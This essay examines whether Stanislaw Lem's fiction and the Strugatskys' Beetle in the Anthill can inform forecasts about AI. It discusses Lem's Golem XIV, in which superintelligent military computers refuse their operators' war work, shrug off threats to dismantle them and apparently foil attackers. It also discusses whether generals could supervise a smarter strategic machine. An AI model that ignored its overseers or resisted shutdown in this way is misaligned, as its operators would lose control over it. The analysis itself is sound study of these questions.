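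He thought they would be slow to improve themselves because neither people nor the network itself can easily interpret its connections. To improve, it would have to train a new network, which takes far more computing than running an old one and needs fresh data from outside. He therefore expected that no single system would get far ahead. He thought two would probably come to dominate, perhaps Google's and Facebook's, or an American one and a Chinese one, and that the main danger would be a war between them. A sudden jump might follow later, when somebody invented a different kind of AI.

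Sciss's argument requires this middling speed. Turchin recognized this, writing that the race is possible only if the machines improve themselves rather slowly and exchange data. But his reasons for expecting slow improvement come from engineering. His reason for expecting exactly two competitors is weaker, an analogy with Mac and PC or with Democrats and Republicans. Lem adds little support on that point, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a well-read Pole in the middle of the Cold War was likely to imagine two rival computers whether or not the next century would contain them.

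Commenters objected to the extrapolation, not to Lem. One argued that neural networks would have to change so much to become fully intelligent that almost nothing true of them in 2016 would still hold, and that one might as well predict AI from the characteristics of steam engines. When someone asked whether the networks would at least remain hard to interpret, the commenter thought not, because successful systems would add structured reasoning with symbols and become easier to understand. Turchin replied that neural networks were closer to general intelligence than steam engines were, and that people tend to overestimate their own achievements by a factor of ten to a hundred.

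Ten years later the leading systems are still neural networks, and their makers can explain only part of what happens inside them, so Turchin was closer to the truth on this point than his critic. But improvement may not have to be slow, since a system could help design and train its successor without understanding its own connections. Turchin also hedged at the end, saying that the age of neural networks might be almost over and that strong AI might arrive before 2020, which makes it hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

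### A swarm without a mind

Unlike the computers in *The Investigation*, the machines in *The Invincible* are not intelligent. A spaceship crew searching for a lost ship on the planet Regis III encounters clouds of tiny metal machines, each about as complicated as a fly, which destroy people's memories with magnetic fields. One of the ship's scientists suggests that they may have evolved from an alien spacecraft's robots, which outlived their makers, went on repairing and copying themselves, and competed for energy. In this theory, the large, clever robots lost over a very long time to small ones that could live on sunlight and gather into a cloud when threatened.

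Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, lists the novel as an example of "intelligent machine swarms". This misses the most interesting part, which is that the swarm has no plan that the crew can recognise, and they can't negotiate with it or deceive it.

The argument is modelled on biology. If machines copy themselves with small variations, and the copies compete, the designs best at surviving will remain, whatever their makers intended. Surviving doesn't always require intelligence, so a machine could become very dangerous without having any. This conclusion is sound, since bacteria already kill people without planning to. But the argument doesn't show that small, simple machines must win. Bacteria and people both survive on Earth, and on a planet with different sources of energy the large robots might have won. Lem chose the planet, so he had a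 lot of freedom to decide the result.

The argument relies most heavily on the machines' ability to copy themselves. In 2026 no machine can build another like itself from sand and ore, and even a single advanced chip requires a long chain of specialised factories. Software comes closer, because computer worms have copied themselves from one machine to another since the 1980s. But people write most of the improvements in worms, so worms have undergone little of the unguided evolution that the novel describes.

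### Soldiers with the skill of a wasp

Lem later described a similar swarm designed by humans. *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century* (Lem, 1983) is written as a review of a military history published in 2105. According to this history, AI became important only when engineers stopped trying to copy the human mind. Experts in 2040 are surprised that their predecessors took so long to notice that 97.8% of jobs don't require intelligence. These jobs require a command of the situation, skill, care and enterprise, all of which insects have.

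His example is a wasp that hunts crickets. She paralyses a cricket without killing it, digs a burrow, goes in to check for damp and ants, drags the cricket inside and lays an egg in it. Lem suggests that a nervous system the size of the wasp's might be able to drive a lorry to a distant city, if evolution had programmed it for that. His engineers therefore give up on artificial intelligence, build artificial instinct, and fill the battlefield with "synsects", or synthetic insects.

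Cost is another reason the armies in Lem's account turn to small machines. A military aircraft cost about as much as a good car in the First World War and as much as thirty cars in the Second. By the end of the century the price is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and planners calculate that a superpower will be able to afford only 20 to 25 new planes over the next eighty years. A handful of artificial circuits costs no more than a handful of corn. Small machines are also better able to survive nuclear weapons. Lem compares them to insects, which by his figures kept at least 700,000 of their roughly 750,000 species through the disaster that killed the dinosaurs. An atomic bomb dropped on a cloud of synsects makes a hole that soon closes.

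Lem's argument, without the invented history, is that most work, including fighting, takes competence but not thought, that competence without thought is easier to build, and that many cheap machines beat a few expensive ones. Each side also fears that the other will build such machines first. As a result, swarms of machines replace human soldiers.

Lem's argument depends most on the claim that instinct is easier to build than intelligence, and he supports it badly. He writes that instinct appeared almost a billion years before intelligence, which is "clear proof that it is easier to produce." But its age also means that evolution has had much longer to perfect it. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it is easy to make computers do some things that people find hard, such as playing a good game of draughts, and very hard to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old.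 Progress since then mostly supports Moravec. As of 2026, language models can write essays and computer programs, but reliable robots for ordinary physical work are still scarce.

Lem's prediction about cheap machines was more accurate. In Ukraine, drones costing a few hundred dollars have destroyed tanks worth millions. The economics are close to what he described, though these drones are much larger than insects, come from factories, and often have human pilots.

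Lem was less successful in arguing that the race cannot stop. His narrator reports a mathematical proof that disarmament is impossible, because governments take longer to agree on banning a weapon than engineers take to invent the next one. This assumes that a treaty has to name each weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers germs and toxins whatever their origin or method of production, so a new germ doesn't need a new treaty. The Soviet Union nevertheless went on making such weapons in secret. Lem's own plot also undermines the proof, because the powers do reach an agreement at the end of the century, though he doesn't describe what kind.

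In the story, parliaments can also lose control without an arms race. Politicians can't keep up with events, so they hire expert advisers and later use computers. They believe they are reaching their own conclusions, but the computers have already selected and processed the material they reason from. Each party boasts that it has the best computer, and when two computers disagree, a third is used to settle the matter. Everybody acts reasonably and nothing breaks down. Zebrowski (2021) argues in *Artificial Instinct* that Lem's robot stories are an overlooked philosophy of AI because they focus on human and social failures more than on technical breakdowns, and these politicians are a good example. Their situation is also easier to believe in 2026 than Sciss's, because an official who asks a language model to summarise a long report is already relying on it to select what to mention.

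### The same ideas without a plot

In *Summa Technologiae* Lem asks how people could build something more intelligent than themselves. He answers, in passages that Brown quotes, that they don't have to understand it. They can treat it as a "black box" and judge it by what it does, just as people use their brains all their lives without knowing how they work. Evolution produced the brain without a design or a theory, whereas human language, Lem remarked, constructs only philosophies, not philosophers. Engineers could therefore imitate evolution and grow a machine intelligence instead of drawing up plans for one.

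He also explained why people would want to do this. According to Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014), Lem thought that science would eventually produce more information than human brains could handle. Progress would then stall, and civilisation might fall into a crisis from which it never fully recovered. His remedy was to automate thinking, which meant that people could keep control of their fate only by handing much of it to minds they couldn't fully understand.

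People in *The Investigation* give up control because they fear a rival, while here they give it up because they have more knowledge than they can manage by themselves, and even a single country with no enemies would face the same pressure. Lem saw the danger in this too, and a few pages after discussing the black box he includes a section called "The Dangers of Electrocracy".

The essays already contain much of the argument, and the stories add very little about mechanisms. Sciss's speech is an essay given to a character, and the 1983 story is a mock review with hardly any characters. Lem eventually stopped writing novels and stories but continued to write theory on the same subjects, so he evidently didn't need a plot to go on thinking about machines. Brázda (2021) collects the possible reasons for this change in *Kybernétův skeptický stín*.

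Lem commits to an outcome more firmly in his stories than in his essays. Siewierski, one of Lem's translators, writes in *W kręgu eseistyki Stanisława Lema* that the bold generalisations in the essays come with digressions and rival hypotheses, which cast doubt on what had seemed settled. A forecaster ought to keep several possibilities open like this, as Yudkowsky's example of the stock market showed, but it can leave a reader with nothing definite to react to. When Lem wrote about the discs, he had to choose one outcome. His choice is not evidence of how probable that outcome is, but it gives readers a case to judge. Someone could accept an essay in favour of rule by an efficient machine and still recoil from the discs, and would then have to work out what the essay had left out.

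Krzanowski and Polak (2021) go further in *The Future of AI*, arguing that some of Lem's science fiction is visionary, though not all science fiction is, and that it can show us which questions we forget to ask when we let AI systems control our lives. The second claim is reasonable and close to what Wei Dai meant by insight. "Harmony for whom?" is a good question to ask anyone who proposes to automate a government. Whether Lem was visionary depends on how his predictions turned out.

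### Whether Lem foresaw modern AI

Brown argues that he did, relying mostly on *Summa*. In the early 1960s, programming a machine with explicit rules seemed the more promising way to make it intelligent. Lem thought that a device that worked only "approximately" would be a better model than one that used strict logic to decide what was true and false, because evolution had produced approximate devices first. One candidate he named was the perceptron, a simple neural network that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed a few years earlier. Its artificial neurons were randomly connected, and it learned to recognise letters and digits from examples. Lem suggested that future perceptrons might bring us closer to understanding intuition.

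Lem was right on the broad question. Engineers now train large neural networks on examples rather than writing out the rules they follow. But perceptrons already existed, so Lem was choosing between two well-known approaches, and a coin toss would have had a 50% chance of being right. If a person who understood the matter had a 90% chance, Lem's success has a likelihood ratio of 1.8. A reader who began with even odds on whether he understood it should now put the probability at about 64%. Lem also expected the machines to be approximate and hard to understand, but this should not raise the probability further. One would expect both of any machine that learns from examples, so these predictions largely repeat the first one.

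Training a neural network also resembles evolution only loosely. Evolution tries random changes and keeps the ones that happen to work, whereas engineers calculate whether making each connection slightly stronger or weaker would reduce the network's errors, then adjust all the connections accordingly. Lem was right that the builders wouldn't need to understand the result, but they found a much more direct method than the one he had in mind.

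Brown also likens today's chatbots to a giant gramophone that Lem imagined, which holds a hundred trillion recorded answers. It understands nothing and copes badly with any question that refers back to an earlier one. Its designer keeps improving it, adding the ability to reason and to recognise the same content in different words, until it is an ordinary intelligent machine and nobody can say at which step it began to think. This is a good thought experiment about consciousness, whether or not it predicted anything. It is less accurate as a description of a chatbot, because a language model composes its answers rather than looking them up, and its designers didn't add reasoning one piece at a time.

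Another of Brown's examples is the poetry-writing machine in "Trurl's Electronic Bard", a story from *The Cyberiad* (Lem, 1974), Lem's comic tales about two robot inventors. One of the inventors gathers 820 tons of books on cybernetics and 12,000 tons of the finest poetry. This collection resembles the training data for a language model, but the inventor sits down to read it himself.

Lem's other main theme was that machine minds would be unlike ours. He predicted in *Summa* that nobody would build artificial people, because nobody would need them. He also predicted that thinking machines would not revolt, since the idea of a revolt came from imagining them as human. Turing Church's *Strange consciousness* quotes his view that a machine's personality will differ from a human one as much as a human body differs from "a microfusion cell". Brown finds support for this in language models, which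 do some difficult things well and some easy things badly. But these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can imitate almost anybody. Companies sell them as friends and romantic partners, the sort of artificial person Lem thought would have no market. His prediction is too vague to score as a whole, because he never said how different a machine would have to be, or in what respects.

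Some of his other claims are specific enough to check, and they are wrong. In the 1983 story, bacteria that grow circuits stop the production of microchips around the end of the twentieth century. Lem also writes there that a system with a million parts, each of which fails one time in a million, is certain to break down. If the parts fail independently, the chance that none fails is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of a breakdown is about 63%.

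Lem was more seriously wrong about the course of AI research. He makes fun of the AI enthusiasts who were still programming computers "to carry on stupid conversations" when, in his account, the future belonged to insects. Machines that hold conversations have so far been the most successful AI systems. Anyone who quotes his 1964 remarks on perceptrons should also quote this passage.

Nautilus makes a different criticism, that Lem was too optimistic about people. He believed humanity would always strive for what is beautiful and possible, and could hardly accept that it might settle for what is convenient and profitable. But the politicians in the 1983 story let their computers think for them because it is easier, which suggests he had doubts.

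## Golem XIV, Solaris and what an author cannot choose

Lem could have let the large robots win on Regis III by giving the planet different sources of energy. Many endings show nothing about the world because the author could have chosen another. Distrusting all stories for this reason assumes that every author is completely free, but authorial freedom, the extent to which an author could have written a different outcome from the same premises, varies between stories and between parts of the same story. Lem's freedom was limited in two of his best-known books. For *Golem XIV* he had to write lectures by a machine far more intelligent than he was, which an author can't do just by deciding to. He began *Solaris* (1961) without knowing what would happen in it.

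### A character cleverer than its author

Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the complete book in 1981. It consists of documents by and about a computer that the Pentagon ordered as a supreme commander for total war. According to *Potwór z Massachusetts* (Bereś, 2015), the earlier models already outperform human generals, and Golem VI defeats the staff of West Point in manoeuvres in 2020. But the machines become harder to command as they become cleverer. They keep assessing the intelligence of the officers and congressmen they deal with, usually with disastrous results.

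When engineers start Golem XIV, around 2025, it announces that it has no interest in military matters, and threats to dismantle it make no difference. Honest Annie, a machine of a different design, won't speak to anyone. The army's secret rival project, Supermaster, says that general disarmament would be the best guarantee of peace, and the army immediately takes it apart. The Pentagon has spent 300 billion dollars on machines that do philosophy instead of military work. Golem goes to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where it lectures scientists on human evolution and the place of reason in the universe. After its forty-third lecture, Golem and Honest Annie briefly draw an enormous amount of power, then fall silent for good.

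Vernor Vinge had already found out how hard it is to write such a character. In the 1960s he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, and he later tried to write a similar story about a human. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected the second story. In Vinge's account, reproduced on the web page *Vinge's Law*, Campbell's letter begins, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

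Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Similarly, a novelist can reasonably write that a superhuman machine escapes from a locked laboratory, but can only describe the best plan a novelist could think of, not the plan such a machine would choose. This is a serious limit for stories about AI risk, because an account of how something could happen is otherwise among the more useful things a story can offer. Even if the novelist's plan looks feeble, a real machine might have a better one.

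*Vinge's Law* lists three ways, collected by Yudkowsky, that authors can cheat when writing a character smarter than themselves: planting what the character will need in an earlier chapter, choosing only puzzles the character can solve, and declaring that a clever-looking plan works. The novelist Larry Niven added that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, which makes a fast mind easier to portray than a better one. Vinge advised keeping the superhuman character offstage, or writing about it as a child or in disguise. In *Technological Singularity*, he admits that science-fiction writers have a "bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots.

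In *Golem XIV*, a group of terrorists tries to destroy the two computers. The brakes lock on their lorries full of explosives, fires break out, and some of the attackers come down with meningitis. It all looks like bad luck, and nobody can prove that either machine was responsible. The plan works because Lem says it does, and he never has to explain how a computer could give someone meningitis. In a real plan, any step could fail. If a plan needed eight such accidents, each with an independent 90% chance of happening, it would work about 43% of the time.

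### Forewords, lectures and silence

Lem deals with the rest of the difficulty by leaving out most of Golem's thoughts. He prints two lectures and leaves the other 41 in the archives of MIT. Irving Creve, the fictitious scientist who wrote the foreword, explains that most of what Golem says is either incomprehensible to everyone alive or too specialised to publish, and that Golem has simplified the rest for its audience. This gives readers a reason within the story for why the lectures are no cleverer than a very good essay by Lem.

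The 1973 version also included instructions for visitors, some of which appear on Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* page. According to these, Golem has no personality or character in any sense we would understand, but may behave as if it had both, for reasons largely unknown. This warning let Lem make the machine do whatever he liked without readers complaining that it was acting out of character. The fictitious documents therefore gave him more freedom, though their dry official tone suggests that he had less. Such documents can also be very convincing. In his autobiographical essay *Chance and Order*, Lem (1984) recalled that professional historians had read his review of a two-volume German work on the Holocaust, which he had invented, and tried to get hold of the book.

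Lem admitted the deception in an interview with Bereś, comparing himself to a forger who tries to make banknotes indistinguishable from real ones without believing they are real. He said he had glossed over whatever was unclear to him and faked Golem's certainty, since he could not have made the same claims so firmly in his own name. He wrote elsewhere that the machine's views were mostly his own, enlarged as if by a projector, although he would never have seriously advised people to give up being human, as Golem does. Anyone who quotes Golem on what a superintelligent machine would think is therefore mostly quoting Lem's own views, exaggerated and without his doubts.

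Lem doesn't have to forge anything to portray Honest Annie's silence or Golem's own silence at the end, but almost any explanation fits them. The scientists at MIT suspect that the machines have moved on to a reality beyond our universe, but can't rule out that they destroyed themselves in the attempt. An earlier model, Golem XIII, also ran without communicating, and Wojewoda (2025) notes in *Projekt Golem XXV* that its operators attributed this to schizophrenia and switched it off. Readers have to rely on the people who describe the machines in the book to tell a broken one from one too wise to talk to us.

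A reader may also be impressed that three machines, built by different teams, all turn away from war. Inside the story, this would be strong evidence that great intelligence destroys a machine's interest in fighting. Suppose a refusal is four times as likely if that hypothesis is true as if it's false. Three independent refusals would then have a combined likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, which would raise a 10% belief in it to about 88%. Creve could fairly reason like this, but Lem's readers can't, because Lem decided what all three machines would do.

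### The ocean that Lem did not plan

In *Solaris* the psychologist Kris Kelvin arrives at a research station above a planet whose ocean seems to be alive. Scientists have studied the ocean for over a century without finding out what it is or what, if anything, it wants. One crew member has killed himself and another, Snaut, is drunk and terrified. The ocean has been reading the crew's minds and sending each of them a living copy of someone connected with a secret guilt or desire. Kelvin's visitor is Harey, a woman he loved, who killed herself on Earth after he treated her carelessly. Konior (2023) suggests that the ocean could be an archetype of inhuman intelligence, and mentions that several AI companies have named products after the novel.

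Lem told the critic Csicsery-Ronay (1986), in *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, that he had not planned the ocean in *Solaris*. When he wrote the scene with Snaut, he did not know why the man was so afraid of a harmless stranger, and he found out by continuing to write. He then got stuck and could not finish the book for a year, until he suddenly learned "from myself" how the last chapter had to go. Doubinsky (2022) quotes another interview in which Lem said he had never sat down to write with a complete plan.

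These are Lem's own memories from decades later, and nobody can check them against his drafts because he used to destroy his manuscripts. But he had no obvious reason to make them up. He considered himself a rationalist, disliked making such confessions, and would have preferred to say that he had planned everything beforehand.

If Lem is right, he didn't decide on the outcome first and then arrange the plot to reach it. This removes one reason for distrusting the ending, but it doesn't mean that he discovered something about the world. He told Csicsery-Ronay that his characters' mental life was all his own, and asked where else he could have got it. The ending may have surprised him, as the answer to 17 × 24 may surprise someone who works it out, but it still followed from what he started with. If his starting assumptions were wrong, developing the plot carefully wouldn't have corrected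 them.

*Return from the Stars* (1961), which Lem wrote in the same way, shows this. An astronaut returning to Earth after a long voyage frightens a woman, and the word "betrization" comes up. Lem wrote the word before he knew what it meant, and it became a treatment that removes people's aggressive impulses. He later called *Solaris* a good book and *Return from the Stars* a poor one, whose account of social evil was too primitive and "perhaps even false". He explained that a drug might stop people from harming one another on purpose, but it could not remove the unintended harm that comes from their conflicts and their dependence on each other.

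So when a story's outcome surprises its author, the author learns something about their own assumptions, but learns about the world only if those assumptions are true, which someone has to check separately. Lem checked his after finishing the book, by thinking about drugs and societies, and he could have done that without writing the astronaut's story.

### What readers and publishers will accept

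Authors also have less freedom because readers fill in whatever a story leaves out. In "Truth in Fiction" (1978), the American philosopher David Lewis tried to explain how. Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote that Sherlock Holmes has only two nostrils, but it is true in the stories. Lewis's explanation relies, roughly, on the possible worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact. A claim is true in the story if some such world where the claim holds is more like the real world than any such world where it doesn't. In a second version of the definition, he replaced the real world with the world as the author's community generally believed it to be.

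Under Lewis's first version, an author can even be wrong about his own ending. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake killed the victim after climbing down a bell rope. Lewis cited an article that identified the snake as a Russell's viper and said this species can't climb ropes. If the article is right, either the snake got in some other way or Holmes has not solved the case, whatever Conan Doyle thought. Most readers don't know that these vipers can't climb ropes, so they never notice the problem, which is why Lewis needed the second version.

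Lem noticed a similar difference between realistic novels and space stories. He told Csicsery-Ronay that Tolstoy can leave out lavatories because Anna Karenina lives in an apartment and we know it has one. Writers who leave them out of a spaceship have skipped a real problem, which space shuttle crews faced when their toilets got blocked.

Readers have even less to go on when the character is a superhuman machine. They know how apartments work and roughly how frightened or jealous people behave, and will object if a novelist gets these wrong, but they have never met a mind far above their own. Lem admired Saul Bellow's *Mr. Sammler's Planet*, but because he had lived in Poland under the German occupation, he felt that something in its account of those years was not quite right, even though the events were no more incredible than what had really happened. No reader can make that kind of objection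 to *Golem XIV*, so authors have the most freedom on the subjects where people most want guidance.

Readers are much less willing to let an author decide what is right and wrong. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler discussed this in "The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance" (2000), using an example from fellow philosopher Kendall Walton. Suppose a story says that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby, because it was a girl. Readers will accept that Giselda killed her baby and that people in her village approved, but they will conclude that the narrator has terrible moral views rather than accept that she was right.

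Readers can accept the impossible, so impossibility doesn't explain this. In a story by Gendler, God punishes some arrogant mathematicians by decreeing that twelve is no longer the sum of two primes, and readers go along with it, although 5 + 7 is still 12. Gendler argued that readers are unwilling to imagine Giselda's killing as right because they suspect that the author wants them to take the same view of real cases. Other philosophers think that readers cannot imagine it. On either account, Lem could have stipulated that his shiny discs were happy, but he could not have made it right to turn people into discs just by saying so. Frictional's designers had no more control over this than Lem did, and many players of *SOMA* sided with a machine whose work the creative director had expected them to reject.

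Stories are more useful for studying values than for predicting events, because the author only partly controls the reader's judgment. An author can still influence it by choosing what to show. Lem gives Harey fears, love for Kelvin and a wish to die rather than be used as an instrument to study him. As with the robots in *Battlestar Galactica*, a reader's concern for her applies only to machines that share those features.

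The demands of genre restrict what happens in a story more directly. In 2002, before he had seen Steven Soderbergh's film of *Solaris*, Lem heard that its ending was more optimistic than the novel's. If so, he wrote, it was a concession to American ideas about science fiction, which allowed either a happy ending or a catastrophe in space. He thought the whole field had narrowed since its beginnings, and compared H. G. Wells and Olaf Stapledon to the inventors of chess and draughts, and most of their successors to people playing the same games with small variations. Following these rules leaves an author less free, but it doesn't make the story's outcome better evidence, because the rules come from what readers enjoy and are one cause of good-story bias.

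Censorship affects which stories get published. In 1948 Lem wrote *The Hospital of the Transfiguration*, a realistic novel about doctors who try to save mentally ill patients from the German occupiers. It could not be published until 1955 because it did not conform to Socialist Realism, the style the communist authorities required. His cheerful novel *The Astronauts*, about an expedition to Venus from a utopian Earth, came out in 1951, although he later said that such books had contradicted all his experience of life. Anyone who judged the mood of Polish writers in 1951 by the novels published that year would have thought them more hopeful than they were. This is a selection effect, a distortion that comes from counting only some cases. Soviet authors such as the brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky also had to satisfy censors.

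When an author is not free to choose an ending, whether the ending is informative depends on what the limit has to do with the subject. The facts about vipers show something about what snakes can do, while the rules of Socialist Realism show what Polish editors could print.

### The opposite-ending test

A reader can test whether a story's ending is informative by replacing it with the opposite outcome, leaving everything before it unchanged, and asking someone who knows the subject which is more likely. The original ending gives no information about the world if the opposite fits equally well. If the opposite doesn't fit, the story's premises support the original ending, and one can argue from them without the story, as Norton did with Galileo's stones.

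In the novel *Solaris*, Harey asks to be destroyed, and one of the scientists does it without Kelvin's knowledge. Soderbergh's film changes the ending so that the couple end up together. Nothing established earlier about the ocean makes either ending more likely, so neither is evidence of how an alien intelligence would treat people. The scientists' century of failure to understand the ocean, however, follows from the premise. Lem wrote that he wanted to present something that human concepts and images could not capture, and if the ocean is like that, the scientists are bound to fail. But because the premise already contains this conclusion, a reader still has to ask whether any real machine would be so strange. Language models are not, because they learned from human writing.

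Golem's loss of interest in war fails the test. A chess program doesn't get bored with chess as it improves, and a strategic computer might likewise keep planning wars as it gets cleverer. Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He may be wrong, but Lem's three machines are not evidence against him, because an equally coherent book could describe three machines that obey.

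Another part of *Golem XIV* does better. The Pentagon wants a strategist that sees further than its generals, but those generals are supposed to supervise it. If they could tell whether each of its plans was good, they would hardly need it. One can make this argument without mentioning Golem, and its weak point is then easier to find. Checking a plan is sometimes much simpler than inventing it. A beginner who could never have found a checkmate in three moves can confirm it by trying every reply. The generals could therefore supervise the machine when its solutions are easy to check, but a plan for a war that nobody has fought would probably be hard to check.

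*Return from the Stars* shows that the opposite ending can also fit a story's premise better than the one its author wrote. Lem gave people a drug that stops deliberate violence, but he later judged that he had treated the removal of social evil too simply. The same drug would more naturally lead to a future in which nobody hits anybody but factories still poison rivers.

Most endings are somewhere between just as likely as the alternatives and inevitable. Suppose a reader who knows the subject thinks that a story's premises have a 5% chance of coming true, and that its ending would follow 80% of the time if they did. The chance of getting the ending this way is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. A careful author might close the gaps in the plot by adding premises until the ending is certain to follow. But if the longer list has only a 1% chance of coming true, the chance of getting the ending this way falls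 to 1%, even though the plot is tighter.

The test also depends on who applies it. A reader brought up on films about robot revolts may think an ending with an obedient machine is wrong when it is only unfamiliar, so the judge should know about machines or armies, not just about stories. There is also usually more than one opposite ending. If Golem didn't fall silent, it could go on lecturing, take command of the army or ask for a larger building, and a reader who imagines only one of these may find the actual ending more convincing than it is.

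### Writing it out and running it

The best defence of the novelist is that nobody knows what a story's premises imply until somebody has worked through them in detail. A writer can outline a story in which a man raises his own intelligence and changes the world. To write the next scene, the writer must decide what the man does on Tuesday morning, and may find a difficulty that was not visible in the outline. This happened to Vinge, who extrapolated a technology in a straightforward way and, as he put it, found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He learned from the failed attempt that extrapolation breaks down once there are minds greater than ours, and this became the basis of his idea of the Singularity. Because he could not write the story, it had no ending that readers could mistake for evidence.

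While writing one of the lectures in *Golem XIV*, Lem also concluded that a mind doesn't need a personality. His machine can simulate any character, but each one would limit its thinking. If Lem had worked from an outline that simply called for a superintelligent computer, he would probably have given it the personality of a clever man. The idea doesn't depend on the plot, and we can examine it today in language models, which can write as a saint or a murderer on request. It needs qualifying, though, because companies train their models to have a fairly stable character, and this doesn't seem to stop the models from solving difficult problems.

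This defence succeeds as long as the writer's discovery can be stated and checked afterwards. It doesn't make the outcome itself authoritative, and a writer may struggle for reasons unrelated to the subject. Lem abandoned more stories than he published. He sometimes blamed exhaustion, and compared his imagination to a lavatory cistern that takes time to refill.

A computer simulation can more plausibly be said to produce its own result, because its maker also invents the rules but then has to accept what the computer calculates from them. Lem mentioned to Csicsery-Ronay that scientists use simulations for things they cannot work out directly, such as the formation of galaxies. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life (1970) is a much simpler example. It takes place on a grid of squares, each alive or dead. A live square survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours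 are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. All the others are dead at the next step.

Conway guessed that no finite starting pattern could grow for ever, and offered 50 dollars to anyone who could prove or disprove it. Later that year, a group at MIT found a pattern that keeps growing by sending out an endless stream of small moving shapes. Conway had written every rule and was still wrong about the result. Lem could be surprised by Snaut's fear, but he could have written another explanation for it if he disliked the first. Conway could only have got a different result by changing the rules, and everyone would have seen the change.

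The endless stream follows from Conway's rules, and we can't infer anything about living things from it unless they follow similar rules. People who simulate real events also have some of a novelist's freedom, because they can adjust the rules until they get the result they want, or publish one run out of a hundred. But others can change one rule, rerun the program a thousand times and count how often the result stays the same. Readers can't test *Solaris* this way, because if they change one premise, they have to guess how the rest of the book would go.

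Campbell's objection also applies to simulations. A programmer can make a simulated machine win 90% of its battles, just as an author can write that a plan works, but then the programmer has chosen that number. To calculate what a mind like Golem's would do, the programmer would have to build one, and running the simulation could then be as dangerous as running the machine.

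## The Strugatskys' Beetle in the Anthill and decisions made on suspicion

Replacing a story's ending with its opposite works only if the story establishes what happened. In *Beetle in the Anthill*, the Soviet brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky never reveal the fact that everyone in the novel is trying to discover. A magazine serialised the novel in 1979–80, and SF Encyclopedia's *Strugatski, Arkady and Boris* places it in an "even more sombre" phase of their work. A fan later made an illustrated book of the Russian text, Стругацкий and Стругацкий's *Жук в муравейнике* (2020), from a newspaper serial of 1981–82.

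In December 2137, explorers on a nameless planet find a machine at least 40,000 years old. It seems to have been built by the Wanderers, an advanced civilisation that humans know only from its traces, and it contains thirteen fertilised human eggs. Officials on Earth debate whether to seal the machine, destroy it or let the eggs grow. Before they decide, all thirteen eggs begin to divide, and the officials have to plan the upbringing of five girls and eight boys.

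Rudolf Sikorski runs KOMKON-2, the agency responsible for Earth's security. He imagines a person with an ordinary human body, mind and feelings who unknowingly carries a hidden programme that one day takes over. At his insistence, the officials keep the children's origin secret even from the children, separate them and steer them into careers away from Earth. One of them, Lev Abalkin, hopes to study animal psychology, but a commission overrules his teacher and sends him to train as a Progressor, an agent Earth plants in less advanced civilisations to speed up their development.

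When the children are about ten, each develops a mark at the elbow that matches the symbol on one of thirteen discs from the machine. Sikorski's staff call the discs "detonators". In 2178 Abalkin's doctor dies on a distant planet, and Abalkin returns to Earth without reporting to anyone. Sikorski orders the novel's narrator, Maxim Kammerer, to find him. Abalkin eventually walks into Sikorski's office, demands to be left alone and leaves. Later that morning he goes to the museum that keeps the discs, where Sikorski shoots him. Abalkin falls with his fingers a centimetre from the disc with his mark.

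### A beetle or a polecat

The title comes from a hypothesis by Leonid Gorbovsky, one of the officials. In it, curious scientists drop a beetle into an anthill and record how the ants behave. The ants panic and are ready to die for their heap, although the beetle would soon have wandered off without hurting them. If the Wanderers are like these scientists, Abalkin is harmless and the only danger comes from people's reaction to him. By 2178, 70% of the commission overseeing the thirteen accept this. Sikorski longs to believe it too, but asks Kammerer what will happen if Abalkin is a polecat in a henhouse instead.

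The officials had considered several other explanations in 2137. One official thought the eggs were the Wanderers' own genetic reserve, and another thought they were a reserve for restoring the human species if it declined. A third thought the machine was a time capsule that would show people what their distant ancestors were like. Gennady Komov suggested that the children would be go-betweens, human in body but with traces of an alien mind, who could help two very different civilisations communicate. Makhiro Sinoda then pointed out that such go-betweens could just as well be saboteurs.

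Nobody had evidence for choosing between these hypotheses. Sikorski concentrates on Sinoda's much as Yudkowsky's detective concentrated on Mortimer, though Sikorski has a better excuse, because Sinoda's hypothesis could be catastrophic if it were true. Calling the discs "detonators" also makes his suspicion look like an observation, although Kammerer admits that nothing about them showed they could set anything off.

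Two deaths give the characters good reason to conclude that the discs and the foundlings' lives are connected. Researchers destroyed one disc, and two days later a landslide killed the girl with the matching mark, although the other children and the teacher with her survived. If one healthy child in 10,000 dies each year, the chance that a particular child will die in a particular two days is about 1 in 1.8 million. Years later another of the thirteen, Thomas Nilson, died, and his disc vanished from its case. But this connection doesn't show that the discs trigger a programme, since something can be linked to a person's life without controlling what the person does.

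Readers never learn whether Abalkin has a programme or what the Wanderers wanted. Kammerer is still running through the museum when he hears the first shot, so he can't tell us whether Abalkin went for the disc because a programme made him or because he was astonished to see his own birthmark on it.

### Evidence that fits everything

Sikorski has good reasons to be suspicious. Abalkin's doctor examined him every month to make sure he was "still human", and was the only person on that planet who knew Sikorski's private channel. After the doctor's death, somebody calls Sikorski on the channel, looks at him and hangs up. Abalkin also visits Maya Glumova, a childhood friend who is in charge of the discs.

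Kammerer replies that Abalkin talked to Glumova about love and their childhood and never mentioned the museum. Abalkin also visited his old teacher to reproach him for ruining his career. A machine looking for its detonator would have no reason to do that. Sikorski answers that the programme requires something inhuman, and that Abalkin's mind struggles to turn this into something that makes sense to him, so it's natural for him to do strange things.

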